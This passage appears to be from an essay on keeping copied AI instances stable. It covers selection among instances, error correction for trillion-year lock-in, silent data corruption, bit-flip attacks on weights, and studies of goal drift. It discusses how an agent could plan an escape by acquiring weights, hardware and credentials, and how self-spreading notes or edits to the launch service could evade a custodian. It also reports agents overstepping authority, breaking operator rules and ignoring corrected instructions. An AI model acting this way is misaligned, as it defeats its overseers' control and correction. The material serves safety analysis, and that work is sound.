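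Goldsby and colleagues ran 30 populations at each level of damage. When the work caused no damage, sterile cells stayed rare. At a mutation chance of 0.00075 per instruction, they came to make up 72% of cells on average and did 99% of the damaging work. A typical sterile cell performed 64 damaging computations, compared with an average of 0.6 for a germ cell. At damage levels ten and a hundred times higher, sterile cells became less common again, because the work ruined the cells that attempted it.

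Some cells first took on most of the dirty work while they could still found colonies, and the colonies later evolved to make those cells sterile. To test whether the first step mattered, Goldsby and colleagues spread the damage evenly over all eligible cells, so that a cell could not avoid damage by staying idle. Only 6% of cells then became sterile.

Sterile workers also let colonies perform functions that would otherwise have been too harmful. In a harsher world, where some functions did much more damage than others, 27 of 30 populations evolved sterile workers, and 24 of those came to perform the most damaging function. When sterility was unavailable, only 3 of 30 populations performed that function, and they did so far less often. Plausibly, AI operators can take similar risks with a working instance, such as sending it to read hostile web pages or letting it fill its context with failed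 attempts, because no later instance has to start from the result.

The comparison fits contexts better than it fits weights. A present-day model's weights do not change while it works, so their damage rate is zero. At zero damage, Goldsby's colonies gained little from sterile workers. The dirty-work argument would apply to the weights of a system that kept training during use.

Goldsby and colleagues also tested cheating by removing the sterility instruction from some cells in populations with sterile workers and letting the software select those cells as founders. These defectors spread at first because they had more chances to found colonies. But their colonies tended to pass on damaged programs, and competition from other colonies eventually eliminated them. An AI population copied from a single master has no rival populations, so a defector there would get the short-term gain without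 the long-term penalty unless the custodian intervened.

A rival account holds that germlines exist to police competition among a body's cells. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the best-known hypothesis. Without a separate germline, cells could compete to get into the next generation at the body's expense. With one, a muscle cell can promote its genes only by helping the germ cells that share them. On this account, plants can manage without a separate germline because their rigid cell walls stop rogue cells from moving around.

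Radzvilavicius and colleagues doubt the selfish-cell account. An animal grows from a single cell, so if it inherits a selfish mutation, every cell has the mutation and there are no cells without it to exploit. Selfish cells would have to arise and do their damage within one lifetime. They also doubt the dirty-work account, because testes are metabolically active and the cells that make a man's sperm have divided about 400 times by age 30.

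Their own explanation concerns mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and have their own DNA. Each cell division adds copying errors to that DNA, but it also distributes the mitochondria at random, so some egg cells end up with very few faulty ones and natural selection can favour the offspring of those eggs. In their model, setting egg cells aside early is beneficial only when copying errors are frequent relative to background damage.

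For AI, the policing account is the most relevant, and the objection to it has less force because a population of self-copying instances need not restart from a single copy every generation, as an animal restarts from a single cell. A selfish variant could spread at the expense of the rest for years. The mitochondrial model is a reason not to read too much into the biology. When copying makes very few errors, as in software, it is better in the model to let cells diverge so that selection has good ones to work with. That suits a breeder who wants improvement, like the employer Shulman imagined, but not a custodian who wants constancy. Germlines have never provided constancy, and animals with strict ones still evolve because every population contains many germlines that mutate and compete. The master-copy design differs from biology in allowing only one germline.

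### A single escape

A reader's comment below Yudkowsky's post raises a problem that the list of conditions does not cover. In the comment's example, nanobots replicate until a separate circuit shuts replication off. If one mutation disables the circuit in one nanobot, its offspring also lack a working circuit and multiply exponentially. A single step of selection is enough for disaster, so no complex adaptation has to evolve.

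The objection is correct, and the Price equation can't be used to rebut it. A low probability of uncontrolled copying doesn't rebut it either if the population is large. With a million instances, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per day of producing an uncontrolled copy, the first such copy appears after a thousand days on average. From then on, that copy and its descendants belong in the self-copying column of the table.

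The best reply is that the nanobots were badly designed. They had everything they needed to replicate, and only one part held them back, so losing that part was enough to free them. A working instance in the master-copy design lacks the weight file, the hardware and the credentials to start a copy, and would have to acquire all three. Evolution usually solves such problems in steps, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Here an instance that acquires only some of what it needs leaves no descendants, so the next instance starts from the same master and inherits none of that progress.

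That reply works well for random faults but less well for deliberate planning. Yudkowsky observed that complex features of corporations come mostly from human designers, who can produce in one step what evolution would need many generations to find. A capable AI agent could likewise plan a complete escape without selection. The copying rules only stop improvements from evolving, so the locks on the weights and the hardware have to protect against a deliberate attempt.

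### Faults that travel outside the instructions

A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way, so it spreads without any change to DNA. Machines could have a similar fault. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix on a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds likely to have the same error, "even with an unchanged blueprint". A checksum on the blueprint would not detect this error, because the error is in the arm.

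Yudkowsky raised the same worry about nanodevices and answered it with a calculation. Suppose a device normally copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a lucky prion that saves one carbon atom cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. Such a small difference in reproduction makes the covariance tiny too. The prion would take over a billion rounds of copying, or about 42,000 years, to spread from 1% of the population to 99%.

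This is a good answer for atoms but a poor one for language models, because a single sentence of text can change a model's behaviour a great deal. A better reply for the master-copy design is that the prion spreads only if the faulty arm builds the next arm. In this design the custodian's servers build each new instance from a verified file, so a working instance's defects have no direct route into a new one. The servers could develop a fault that affects every instance they start, but it would affect them all alike, so there would be no differences for selection to act on.

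Natural selection can still act indirectly, through text. Instances read what other instances have written in messages, shared documents and any memory kept outside the instance. If a note leads its readers to write similar notes, the note is a replicator and the instances are its hosts. The Price equation applies to notes as well as to animals, with w as the number of new notes that each one gives rise to. Notes that are rewritten more often will become more common, and variants will arise because models paraphrase. All seven of Yudkowsky's conditions could hold for the text even if no instance ever reproduces. Freitas and Merkle judge replicators less safe the more versatile the memory they can pass to their offspring, and less safe still if different kinds can exchange information. The four rules restrict the copying of instances, so the custodian has to deal with the copying of text separately.

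### Selection without reproduction

The last objection is that selection does not need reproduction at all. One version of it depends on how fitness is defined. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* defines an individual's fitness as its number of offspring at a later time, counting the individual itself if it is still alive. A working instance then has a fitness of one if it survives the period and zero if it does not. Any trait that prolongs survival therefore covaries with fitness, so the selection term is not quite zero. The last column of the table shows the size of this effect, a rise from 1% to 2% that then stops.

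A more serious version comes from *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026), which simulates two types of unit, A and B, that never reproduce. The environment produces both, and an extinction wipes out every unit at regular intervals. While A units exist, they alter the environment so that it produces more A units in future, and the alteration outlasts them. Biologists call this niche construction; a beaver's dam is the usual example. B started with twice A's production rate, but when resources were unlimited and only A could alter the environment, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions.

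Papale and colleagues then made B last 20 time steps and A only 10, with both produced at the same rate. When neither type altered the environment, B's longer life gave it a majority that levelled off about 20 steps after each extinction. When A could alter the environment, it quickly took over despite its shorter life. In the largest simulation, a grid of a hundred linked environments, only one environment produced A at the start, and units had a 1% chance of moving to a neighbouring environment at each extinction. A dominated the whole grid after 20 extinctions and had nearly eliminated B after 35.

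These simulations are a proof of concept and involve no new mutations, so they show one existing type displacing another, not a new trait being built up. In them, a type that only survives longer gains a fixed surplus. It takes over only if its units make lasting changes to whatever produces new units, so a custodian has to prevent those changes.

In the master-copy design, a service starts each new instance from the master. With only one master, the service has no second type to favour. Instances that make themselves popular with customers may lead the custodian to start more instances, but the new ones don't inherit the popular ones' acquired habits. This protection weakens if the custodian runs several masters for different trades and allocates computing power by demand, because popular instances can then increase their own type's share.

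Marks can also change what happens to instances after they start. If holders of a habit leave text that makes others ten times as likely to acquire it, u rises from 0.1% to 1% and the habit's share rises from 1% to about 9%. If more holders leave more such text, u keeps rising. An instance that writes code for the launching service could have a larger effect, for example by changing the instructions that every new session receives. To block this kind of selection, the custodian has to put the launching service and its standard instructions behind the same controlled channel as the weights.

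## Error correction and the argument for trillion-year stability

If every new instance comes from the master version, the population can keep its character only as long as the master stays intact. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest argument that something like a master could last almost indefinitely. The paper covers AI-run institutions in general, which would need to preserve files such as a master version.

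### The premises

Finnveden and colleagues assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument then has five premises:

1. A stored mind can hold values in great detail.
2. Error correction can repair small-scale damage to digital data.
3. An institution can spread copies so widely that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy them all.
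4. The institution can build AI systems that pursue the stored values and go on pursuing them.
5. An institution that starts with uncontested economic and military power can keep it.

An institution might store its values as a mind because written rules leave gaps. The Bible, for example, doesn't record enough of its writers' views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology raises. An AI could discuss such cases at length with an institution's founders. The institution could then store that AI and start it afresh from the stored version whenever it needed an answer to a hard case. An emulation of a founder's brain would serve the same purpose. For a language model, storing the mind means storing the weights, though whether identical weights guarantee identical goals is a separate question.

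Finnveden and colleagues are confident in the premises about storage and power but less sure of the fourth. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but an AI that learns on the job can change even when the computer makes no errors. They suggest remedies such as frequent resets and votes among copies, but admit that they can't rule out every source of drift.

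Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim in "AGI and Lock-In" that AGI-based institutions could last "for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long by stagnating completely. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, and could be ruled out by undiscovered physics, since people have studied physics for only a few centuries. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

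These claims are about feasibility, and they rest on the large assumption that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the institution. Finnveden and colleagues do not argue that anyone will or should do this. They warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, though they would consider making some basic human rights permanent. *Better Futures* is later work from Forethought, which hosts *AGI and Lock-in* on its website. It does make a claim about likelihood, in a section headed "Persistent path-dependence is likely, soon".

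### How a code repairs data

The simplest error-correcting code is repetition. A computer stores three copies of each bit, which triples the storage needed. If one copy flips, the computer uses the value of the other two.

Parity checks need fewer extra bits than storing three copies. A parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones, so a single flip anywhere in the group makes the record wrong. One parity bit can show that something has changed but not where. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found that overlapping parity checks can locate the error. The Hamming (7,4) code stores four data bits in a block of seven, whereas three copies of the same data would take twelve. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and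 4 fail and check 1 passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 6, so the computer flips bit 6 back.

The number of positions in which two blocks differ is their Hamming distance. Ellery and Eiben, who want error correction in their lunar machines, give the general rule that a code can correct any e errors in a block if its valid blocks are all at least 2e + 1 apart. A damaged block is then still closer to the original than to any other valid block. Triple repetition corrects one error because its valid blocks, 000 and 111, are three apart, and fivefold repetition corrects two because its valid blocks are five apart.

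Real damage often hits neighbouring bits together. Reed–Solomon codes handle this by treating a group of bits, usually eight, as one symbol, so that a burst of flips inside a symbol counts as a single error. The version that Ellery and Eiben describe for spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols, which takes only 14% more storage, and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in the resulting block of 255. Spacecraft combine it with another code, and engineers can keep nesting codes to lower the error rate, but this uses more memory.

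With repetition, pushing the error rate towards zero means storing each bit more and more times. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that there is a better way. Every noisy channel has a capacity, and at any rate below that capacity, some code with long enough blocks makes the chance of error as small as anyone likes. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the capacity in data bits per stored bit is

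C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When 1% of bits flip, the channel capacity C is 0.92, so about 9% extra bits are enough in principle. The same mathematics applies to storage, where the channel is the time between writing the data and reading it. Shannon's theorem doesn't provide the code, but Finnveden and colleagues note that the best modern codes come close to the limit. The chance of error can be very small but never zero, so any fixed code will fail if it runs for long enough.

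### Reliable computing from unreliable parts

Processors make mistakes too. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from unreliable components, provided each component fails rarely enough. The machine performs each small step of a computation on several pieces of hardware and passes on the most common result. The vote-counter that picks this result can also fail, so the machine uses many vote-counters in parallel. Each signal travels on a bundle of wires, and each vote-counter feeds one wire of the next bundle. If a few vote-counters fail, they corrupt only a few wires, and the next round of voting overrides those wires.

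Error correction requires a modest amount of extra work. Suppose a computation has w operations, and the machine performs each one k times and takes the majority result. The chance that a majority is wrong falls exponentially with k, roughly as e^(−ck) for some constant c, so the chance of an error anywhere in the computation is at most about w × e^(−ck). To hold that chance steady as w grows, k has to grow in proportion to log w, so the total work grows as w log w. Going from 10¹⁵ operations to 10³⁰ roughly doubles the hardware needed per operation. Finnveden and colleagues cite later schemes that are more efficient.

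Von Neumann's method and the storage codes both work only with discrete values. An analogue voltage that has drifted slightly is still a possible voltage, so a repair program can't detect the error. Almost all AI systems run on digital hardware, so they meet this requirement.

### A trillion weights for a trillion years

A master version with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Finnveden and colleagues link to a calculation of the storage needed for a billion years. It uses an error rate for working memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, and long-term storage can probably do better. The same method works for a trillion years, or 3.65 × 10¹⁴ days. Once a day, a program compares the copies and sets each bit to the majority value.

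Errors in a single copy can't be found by comparing it with other copies. About 240 of its bits flip every day, and over a trillion years each bit flips about 5,500 times, which turns the data into random noise.

With three copies, a bit is permanently corrupted only if two of its copies flip on the same day, and there are three possible pairs. With five copies, three must flip on the same day, which can happen in ten ways.

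| | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per bit per day | 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² = 6.8 × 10⁻²² | 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ = 3.4 × 10⁻³² |
| Times 1.6 × 10¹³ bits: wrong bits per day | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Average wait for the first wrong bit | 250,000 years | 5 quadrillion years |
| Wrong bits after a million years | 4 | 0.0000000002 |
| Wrong bits after a trillion years | about 4 million | about 0.0002 |

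Four million wrong bits would be only one bit in four million, but they would almost certainly wreck the model. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one of the 16 bits in each weight is the leading bit of the exponent. Flipping it turns a weight of 0.01 into a number with 37 digits. About 250,000 of the errors would fall on these leading bits. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit is 1 in 5,000, and the copies take up ten terabytes of storage.

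In theory, the spacecraft code does far better. With 14% extra storage and daily repair, the expected number of unrepairable blocks over the trillion years is about 10⁻¹¹⁸. But this figure covers only the case where 17 unrelated accidents hit the same small block on the same day. A failed drive or a software bug would have damaged many symbols at once long before that happened.

### Errors that copies share

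The table multiplies the chance of a flip by itself, which is valid only if the copies fail independently. Over a trillion years, each copy has about 9 × 10¹⁶ flips. If a common cause made one flip in 10¹⁶ strike the same bit in every copy, about nine bits would end up wrong however many copies the custodian kept. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware errors, but not for larger events such as a meteor hitting a computer. The assumption may well be fair for small errors, but nobody could confirm it to the precision needed here. At 240 flips a day, it would take over 100 billion years to observe 10¹⁶ flips in one copy of the file.

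Measurements from large computing fleets give some reason for concern, at least about processors. A processor can produce a wrong result without any sign of a fault, which is called *silent data corruption*. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains that error-correcting codes miss such errors, and that heat, heavy workloads and large numbers of devices make them more likely. An error-correcting code on the memory can't detect that a number is wrong if the processor miscalculated it but stored it correctly.

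According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent corruption for six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, or about one per 390 years of a single chip's work. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected chip interruptions in that run to silent corruption. These figures include only corruption that interrupted training and that engineers traced to its cause, so there may have been more. *LLM-PRISM* also cites Google's estimate that a silent corruption event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

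The errors also cluster. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated faults in the logic gates of a data-centre chip for three million simulator-hours. It describes several bits flipping together, and errors that line up with the groups of threads the chip runs in lockstep. According to *LLM-PRISM*, heavy use can also activate defects that would pass the factory's stress tests. Repeating a calculation on a defective chip may therefore repeat the error, so the results can't be treated as independent votes.

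Silent corruption can also reach the master while the custodian is training a new version. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* injected faults while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single chip, and found that a fault in one place could seriously corrupt the training. Detection is now an active field of research. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites a study that draws on 35 million chip-hours and a system that does training work twice. Doing the work twice shows when the results disagree, but a third run is needed to show which result was wrong.

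The obvious precaution is to repair each copy on a different machine, preferably with chips of different designs. Intel's Pentium processors of 1994 divided certain numbers incorrectly because a lookup table was missing a few entries. Taking a majority vote among Pentiums would not have corrected the error, however many were used, because they would all have produced the same wrong answer.

### Keeping the repairs going

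Repairing the master daily for a trillion years would require about 6 × 10²⁷ majority votes, one per bit per day. If a single program took each vote and wrote the result to all five copies, any mistake would be permanent, because the copies would then all agree on it.

A better arrangement uses five machines, each of which reads all five copies but rewrites only its own. A mistaken vote then damages only one copy, and the others outvote it the next day. Even if the voting machines made as many errors as the memory does, the expected number of wrong bits after a trillion years would rise only from 0.0002 to 0.0016. This is a small version of von Neumann's bundle of wires. The arrangement does not protect against a bug that all five repair programs share or a faulty update that reaches all five at once.

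Storage media also age, and a majority vote can't restore a set of drives that have all lost their magnetism. If the custodian replaced the drives every ten years, each copy would go through 100 billion replacements over a trillion years. Random flips are a minor problem by comparison. With five copies at the same error rate, daily repair could stop for over 3,000 years before the flips produced one wrong bit on average, and ordinary drives would fail long before then.

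More durable media are in development. Physics World describes three that interest Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. Lasers can write data into quartz crystals, but each crystal is about the size of a hockey puck, and Cerf thinks organising the data still needs "real work". The founders of Cerabyte, a start-up, claim its ceramic could keep data virtually forever. Cerf seems to like DNA best. It is robust when dry, and he points out that life has relied on it for billions of years, though no single DNA molecule has lasted that long. Life has kept its information by constantly copying and repairing it, while natural selection removed the worst errors. The master-copy design lacks that selection. A durable medium would let a master survive a long interruption, provided somebody could still build a machine to read it.

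Whatever the medium, repairs need electricity and factories that can make replacement parts, with no long interruption in either. This ties premise 2 to premises 4 and 5. The file stays intact because an institution maintains it, and the institution stays loyal to its values because its AI systems come from an intact file. This mutual dependence is logically consistent, but a serious failure of either could cause both to fail, so judging the storage premise on its own is misleading.

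Keeping copies at separate sites protects against local accidents. The calculation that Finnveden and colleagues link to assumes that each site has an independent 0.1% chance per day of being destroyed by an accident, and that the custodian replaces it within a day. The chance of losing all five sites on the same day is then 10⁻¹⁵. Over a billion years, the chance of this happening is 0.04%, but over a trillion it is 31%. Under the same assumptions, adding a sixth site reduces the trillion-year figure to 0.04%.

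Global disasters violate that assumption. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion.

Part of the argument for trillion-year stability is that an AI civilisation would be much hardier than a human one, and biological diseases would not affect it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. Complex life on Earth will die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, so the AI copies would eventually have to move to other solar systems.

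This is persuasive for a few million years. But a trillion years is ten billion centuries, so to have even a 37% chance of lasting that long, the institution would need an average risk of failure below one in ten billion per century from all causes combined, including sabotage and its own mistakes. An argument about dust clouds can't establish that. Premise 3 makes an exception for intelligent action, so the conclusion depends mostly on the premises about loyalty and power.

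### Karnofsky's doubts and Hanson's objections

In 2021, a year before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared, the writer Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of a series of essays about AI and the long-term future. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls the earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied on informal notes by Riedel. Karnofsky defends lock-in as a serious possibility but remains "far from confident" in the reasoning.

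Karnofsky also uses "error correction" more broadly than engineers do, to mean keeping copies of anything important and reversing any changes to it. One example is a virtual world of digital people that resets itself if some key feature changes. The correct value of a stored bit is the one its custodian wrote. Correcting errors in a society requires somebody to decide which changes count as errors and to have the power to reverse them, and coding theory doesn't address either requirement.

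Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the storage argument and proposes ways to prevent lock-in, such as adding random noise to an AI's weights and forcing it to restart regularly, which would interrupt its control and give others a chance to intervene. Finnveden and colleagues instead recommend resets to keep AI systems loyal. The effect of a reset depends on who can trigger it and who controls the saved state. An institution that restarts its own AI systems from its own master version strengthens the lock-in.

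Robin Hanson makes a more basic criticism in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). Hanson was reviewing a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, but the objections apply here too. Hanson denies that immortality brings stable values. He argues that software is immortal but "consistently rots", and that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely but their values often change a great deal.

The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because a firm has no exact earlier copy to restore. The point about software is stronger. Old programs usually stop working even though every bit is intact, because the operating systems and hardware around them have changed. A perfectly preserved master could likewise need chips that nobody makes anymore, or give confident but outdated advice. The custodian could update the master, which means giving up exact preservation, or try to keep its surroundings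 from changing. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution sufficiently concerned about drift might have to halt technological progress, which is partly why they are much more confident about stability over millions of years than over trillions.

Both critics worry about competition. Karnofsky thinks that rivalry between societies is the source of change most likely to outlast advanced technology, though it might end if one power gained a decisive lead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements proved easier to defend than to attack. Hanson doubts that any single power will take over the world, and says that one that did would still meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also expect the first encounter to be billions of years away, and consider aliens the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise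 stable society. They note a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled its own cluster by then would never face outside interference again.

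## Whether identical weights mean identical goals

An institution that kept its master version intact for a trillion years would have preserved a file, but its founders presumably wanted to preserve a goal. For the file to preserve the goal, it must keep producing the same outputs for the same inputs, and that behaviour must keep serving the same goal. Finnveden and colleagues count an AI as having a goal if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving it, so whether a goal survives depends partly on the world in which the AI acts.

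An AI might tell people who smell gas to ring a certain number. A processor fault could garble the number even though the weights are intact. Even if the processor worked perfectly, the gas company could change its number, and the AI would then no longer help anyone despite behaving exactly as before.

### The same weights, different answers

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. When a server runs a language model, the order depends partly on how many requests it processes together.

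For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The program always picked the most likely next token, yet they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also slowed the server. In a separate test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a program for serving language models.

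Both birthplaces are correct, and most rounding differences are probably as harmless as this one. They matter more when a model reasons at length, because one changed word early on can change the rest of the argument. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a larger set of 500 problems, accuracy varied by only 1 point. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit almost eliminated the variation.

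A custodian can therefore get exactly repeatable behaviour, with some loss of performance, as long as the hardware stays the same. But Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same multiplication may give a different result on another chip or software version, and over a million years the custodian would replace the chips many times. The custodian would so have to store an exact specification of the arithmetic with the weights and make every new machine follow it.

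Providers also change the weights on purpose. They often use quantization, which compresses each weight into fewer bits to save memory. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the same open-weight model has performed differently across providers, which is consistent with differences in compression, prompt templates and serving software. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers may also replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling users. The check before use catches compression and replacement only if it covers the file that the servers load.

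### What one flipped bit can do

Attackers can sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory, and simulations of such attacks show how much a model's behaviour depends on its weights being stored exactly. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five published methods to pick 64 bits per method in each of three language models, then flipped the bits one at a time. With the most damaging method, 62 of the 64 flips in Mistral-7B cut accuracy on a multiple-choice exam by at least half, and 63 of the 64 in Llama-2-7B cut it by between a tenth and a half. None of that method's flips noticeably harmed Gemma-2, but three flips chosen with another method halved its accuracy. Flipping the positions chosen in Llama-2 also crippled image-reading models that other developers had built on it, so a weak spot in a master can carry over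 to models derived from it.

Some of the damage was harder to spot. For at least 14 of the bits that a second method picked in Llama-2, flipping the bit lowered accuracy by less than a tenth but made the model repeat one answer for more than half of the questions. *SBFA* (2025) reports single bit flips that pushed Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models below the accuracy of random guessing while leaving the altered weight within the normal range for its layer. A custodian who checked only for unusual weights would miss such a flip, but comparing the file's fingerprint with the approved one would reveal it.

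Random flips usually do much less damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that each flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of a small model with 125 million weights. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 wrecked it. The weights were stored as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so a flip could not produce the enormous numbers that it can in bfloat16. A model can thus survive thousands of errors but fail from a single badly placed one, which is a good reason to insist on an exact copy. However, these experiments measured loss of ability and did not test for flips that would leave a model competent but change its goals.

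### What surrounds the weights

A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and everything else in its context. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, and used another model to score what each agent did. They found that GPT-5.4 ranked values differently when it acted as an agent than when it answered multiple-choice questions. The software around a model also shifted the ranking, and "skill" files, which contain instructions for particular kinds of work, shifted it more.

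Models with quite different weights often ranked moral values similarly. Two Claude models, a GLM model and a Qwen model ranked five values in the same order, with loyalty highest and authority lowest. Identical weights seem neither necessary nor sufficient for identical priorities, at least as this test measures them.

Context can change a model's stated views within one session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Reading long texts also shifted some models' views, including Grok 4's on 27.2% of political questions, though the shifts were smaller when models chose their own material through web research.

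Geng and colleagues chose many of the debate questions because the models disagreed on them, so the figures describe views on contested issues rather than a model's views in general. They also tracked which tools the models chose when the choice implied a view. After the debates, Claude's tool choices changed in 40% of cases, much more often than its stated positions did. Asking an instance whether its views have changed may therefore miss some of the change.

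### Goal drift in long-running agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift directly. They gave agents a simulated investment fund to manage and a goal such as maximising profits. They then used news articles and emails from stakeholders to press the agents towards the opposite goal, cutting carbon emissions, without ever ordering them to switch. The drift score is the drop, under this pressure, in the share of its budget that an agent put into stocks that served its original goal. A drop from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

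When the prompt only stated the profit goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93, averaged over 20 runs. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly, and the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues attribute part of the drift to pattern-matching, in which a model becomes more likely to continue patterns in its context as the context grows.

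Newer models do better on this test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with models from 2025 and found practically no drift over 30 steps. In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted while running the fund, and a newer model then received its whole history and took over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder variant.

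A new instance copied from a perfect master can still pick up its predecessor's drift from the history passed on in a fork or memory file. Menon and colleagues also tried changing an agent's goal by editing its system prompt halfway through a run. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so correcting the instructions may not take effect while the old history remains in the context.

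An agent that drifts from its instructions can be moving toward a preference already in its weights. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 tasks in a row, with a standing rule and arguments against it planted in code comments. Under one rule, the agent had to skip a repeated login check to save time. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. It barely drifted when the rule was to put security first and the comments contained arguments for speed. Presumably its training had given it a preference for security, and the comments led it to act on that preference.

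Whether this counts as drift depends on whose goal the custodian means to preserve. The agent abandoned the operator's instruction but kept the master's trained preference. Anyone who can add comments to the code can exploit this by inventing a security concern to stop the agent from following a legitimate order. Without that risk, a custodian could welcome the behavior. Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted in the opposite direction under pressure, giving up a rule that protected users' privacy.

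Restarting an instance from a clean state removes what it has picked up, but not a tendency that the same weights and the same task bring back every time. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that overstep the authority their users gave them. The researchers ran each task four times, and on tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in roughly 83–86% of runs on average.

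The investment and coding experiments lasted a few dozen steps at most, and their designers deliberately applied pressure, so nobody can extrapolate from them to a rate of drift per century. But they do show that an agent can depart from its goal within a single session without any change to its weights.

### When the concepts change

An AI that learns may also replace the concepts that define its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything in its model of the world. De Blanc calls such a model an "ontology" and this problem an ontological crisis. The agent has to translate its goal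 into its new ontology before it can plan again.

De Blanc proposes a way to do this and tries it on a toy example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program looks for a map φ from the new cells to the old ones, and a second map back, that make the two models' predictions of movements and observations match as closely as possible. If U scores the old cells, the new score for a cell x is U(φ(x)), averaged when x corresponds to more than one old cell. The best map from ten runs was roughly as follows.

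| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, half each | 3 | 4 |

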